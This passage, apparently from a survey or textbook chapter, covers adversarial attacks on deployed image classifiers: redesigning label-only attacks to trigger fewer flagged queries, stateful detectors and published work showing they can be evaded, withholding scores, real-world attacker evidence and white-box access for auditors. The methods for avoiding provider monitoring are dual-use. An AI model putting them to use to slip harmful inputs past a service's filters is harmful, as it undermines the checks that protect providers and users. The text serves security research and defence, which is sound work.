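The redesign changes how an attack measures its distance from the decision boundary. A binary search over 1,000 positions takes about ten queries, and the service flags about half of them. A line search starts on the accepted side and moves towards the original image one step at a time, so it stops at its first flagged query but may need up to 1,000 queries. OPT benefits most because 98% of its queries measure distances. HopSkipJump uses only 7% of its queries for this. The rest are probes at the boundary, and the service flags about half of them however the attacker arranges them. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced those probes with OPT's distance measurements.

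Under ℓ2, the redesigned OPT makes 267 fewer flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump but about 1.7 million more queries in total. By the cost formula, this lowers the total cost only if a flagged query costs at least about 6,300 times as much as an ordinary one. For the redesigned HopSkipJump, the threshold is about 3,300 times.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated the real ratio from the published rules of two social networks. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photos in an album, and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. They concluded that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as roughly 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. Both break-even points fall inside that range, so it is unclear whether the redesigned ℓ2 attacks would help an attacker. The redesigned RayS clearly would, because it makes about 140 fewer flagged queries and only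 about 60 more queries in total.

Debenedetti and colleagues also ran both versions of RayS on 200 images against the commercial detector with the five-point rating, counting ratings of 4 and 5 as flagged. The original needed 225 queries to bring the median change down to 32/255, and 172 of them were flagged. The redesigned version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. On a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, the original attack would use up about 25 accounts and the redesigned one about 12, though the detector itself imposed no such penalty. A change of 32/255 is noticeable and four times the ImageNet budget. They suspect that the service was harder to fool because it accepts only whole colour steps. With 200 images, this test is much better evidence than the earlier demonstrations of how many queries and flags an attack typically takes, though it covers only one service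 and one family of attacks.

Counting flagged queries also reduces the advantage of score-based attacks over label-only ones. A score-based attack usually starts at the original image, so the service flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds. If it succeeds on its 100th query, the service may have flagged the first 99, about as many as for the redesigned RayS in the ImageNet test. A transfer attack risks being flagged only on its final submission.

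The best attack therefore depends on the ratio of the two costs, which varies between services. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts label-only attacks to any given ratio and reports lower total costs than Debenedetti and colleagues' redesigned attacks.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

A provider can also compare queries with one another. Most query attacks submit hundreds or thousands of versions of the same picture, which few honest users do. Researchers call a defence that looks for this pattern stateful because it stores recent queries. As Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, such a defence raises an alarm when a new query is too similar to the stored ones.

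*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) made an early case for detecting attacks from sequences of queries. It argued that defences against white-box attackers kept failing, while a defender who sees the attacker's queries has an advantage that previous black-box defences had ignored. The paper combined its detector with an existing defence against transfer attacks, because a transfer attacker may send only one image, leaving no sequence to detect.

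*Blacklight* (2020) aimed to make detection fast enough for a large service. It compares queries by probabilistic fingerprints, short summaries that are likely to match when two inputs are nearly identical. In experiments, it often detected attacks after a handful of queries, when they would have needed several thousand to succeed. The paper also tested it against simulated attackers with a perfect estimate of the gradient at every step, who need far fewer queries than real black-box attackers. It detected all the attackers imitating Carlini–Wagner, a white-box method that searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and 81% of those imitating PGD.

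A detection rate has to be judged alongside the false-alarm rate, because honest users also submit similar images, such as several shots of the same scene or repeated edits of one photograph. If a service receives a million images a day and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day, which may far exceed the number of real attacks. A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. Hooda and colleagues derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these defences. They noted that designers had mostly chosen their settings by hand, with little understanding of how much the trade-off could be improved.

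A later paper, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), concluded that these defences did not yet protect models against black-box attacks. The early detection rates were measured against the specific attacks in those first experiments, so a provider should not assume the same rates against an attacker who knows about the defence.

The two kinds of monitoring partly complement each other. An ℓ2 attacker who uses line searches to avoid flagged queries sends over a million similar images that the filter accepts, which gives a stateful detector much more to find. Debenedetti and colleagues did not include stateful detectors in their cost estimates.

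### What a provider gains by hiding outputs

Laboratory experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest how much a provider can gain by withholding scores. They ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and three levels of output. The last column of the table gives the cost at Clarifai's price at the time, $2,400 per million queries.

| Attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Price of the queries |
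|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Removing the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200 but reduced the success rate by only nine percentage points. An attacker with one valuable image may accept a cost of $6,480, but one with thousands of images would probably look for another method. More queries also take longer and give the provider more chances to notice the attack.

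Much of that increase came from the algorithm. The label-only attack estimated each missing score as the share of 50 slightly altered copies that the model still put in the target class. Fifty labels for each score would raise 49,624 queries to about 2.5 million, close to the observed 2.7 million. HopSkipJump and RayS don't need such estimates. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later research reduced that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Hiding scores therefore gives a provider much less protection than it did in 2018.

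Withholding scores doesn't stop transfer attacks, which don't need them. Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked Clarifai with targeted adversarial examples made on an ensemble of ImageNet surrogates, and 18% of them worked. That rate is low for a single image, but an attacker who can choose among many images may need only one to succeed. Papernot's method, which trains a surrogate on the target's labels, had also worked on models hosted by Google and Amazon. The researchers had trained those models through the services on small datasets such as MNIST, which made the models easier to imitate than a provider's own large model.

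Withholding scores also hurts honest customers. For example, a newspaper that filters readers' photographs may want to send borderline cases to a person, and it needs scores to identify them. Coarse ratings are one compromise, though they still give the attacker some information.

The case for withholding the parameters is stronger, because the provider can't count or flag what an attacker does with their own copy. But if the parameters leak, this protection ends, and the provider can restore it only by replacing the model. Parameter extraction through queries is a lesser concern for large models. If the provider distributes the model in a protected form, as in the secure enclave described earlier, it also can't see the queries.

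A provider may also hope to publish a model while masking its gradients. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, did this by enlarging the logits, and the success rate of gradient attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Brendel and colleagues then attacked distilled networks using only their labels. With distillation, the mean squared error of the smallest changes they found rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10, where the distance was about 1.5 times as large. Adversarial examples therefore still existed, only slightly further from the original images. Gradient attacks also worked again once they used the logits.

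Hiding outputs is therefore best seen as a way to make attacks slower and more expensive. It is easy to set up and works alongside query limits and monitoring. White-box testing is still worth running, because the provider already has the parameters and can find out what an attacker could do with them.

### What attackers are seen to do

Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether criminals use any of these methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers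 found tricks that have been known for decades.

According to Apruzzese and colleagues, people reviewed these 9,000 pages because the pages lay close to the detector's decision boundary, so they should not count as 9,000 successful evasions. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) nevertheless describes them as having evaded the detector and treats them as a sign that attackers are turning to adversarial methods.

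In a 2021 contest, participants tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with few queries. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of web pages and phishing rather than an attack algorithm. As Apruzzese and colleagues point out, a ranking by queries alone leaves out the time people spend on an attack, which may matter more to a criminal. They also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none included the cost of human work.

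Some attackers may still have used gradients, since a successful evasion often goes unnoticed and the altered file may not show how the attacker found the change. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their case studies also come from phishing and spam, where an attacker can redesign a whole page or message. An attacker who has to keep a particular image recognisable has fewer simple options.

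A recorded attack on a deployed system shows that the attack is possible, but not necessarily that criminals use it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined case studies mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some of them, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

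More recent papers cite the same study without adding field data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) does so for network intrusion detection systems. It argues that intruders can't read a deployed model's gradients, that outsiders can't readily query such a system, and that simple blind changes are the more practical threat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) is more cautious. It uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, but accepts that real attackers may instead try random changes and keep the best. In that case, a gradient test still shows which evasions exist, but may overstate how quickly a real attacker would find them.

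### Access for outside auditors

An auditor wants to know whether any attack works, while an attacker can stop at the first one that does. An auditor who can only query a model has the same limits as a black-box attacker, and may conclude that the model is safe when the attack was just weak. On RSE, the randomised network described earlier, an audit that relied on the score-based attack NES would have missed most of the errors that a gradient attack found.

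In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) extend this argument to AI systems in general, including language models. They argue that auditors need white-box access, which means being able to inspect a model's parameters and internal calculations, use its gradients, and fine-tune it. This would let auditors search for failures more efficiently, look for the causes, and check whether a model still has abilities that training has only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

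Developers can object that each additional person with access increases the risk that the model leaks, which would give attackers the same white-box access, and that training methods and data may be trade secrets. They can also object that customers couldn't reproduce some white-box findings, such as failures that appear only after an auditor fine-tunes a model that customers can't fine-tune. This second objection applies much less to adversarial examples, because an input found with gradients works for anyone who submits it to the same model, as long as no filter or random step changes it on the way.

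Casper and colleagues propose ways to give auditors the benefits of white-box access while the developer keeps control of the model. Auditors could run gradient and fine-tuning methods through an interface that doesn't let them download the parameters. They could also work at a secure site on the developer's premises, under contracts that restrict what they may take away or disclose.

An interface that gives auditors gradients needs its own limits. A single gradient query to the three-coordinate classifier returns all three weights. Each query to a large network reveals far less, but the developer still has to control who can request gradients, log the requests and limit their number.
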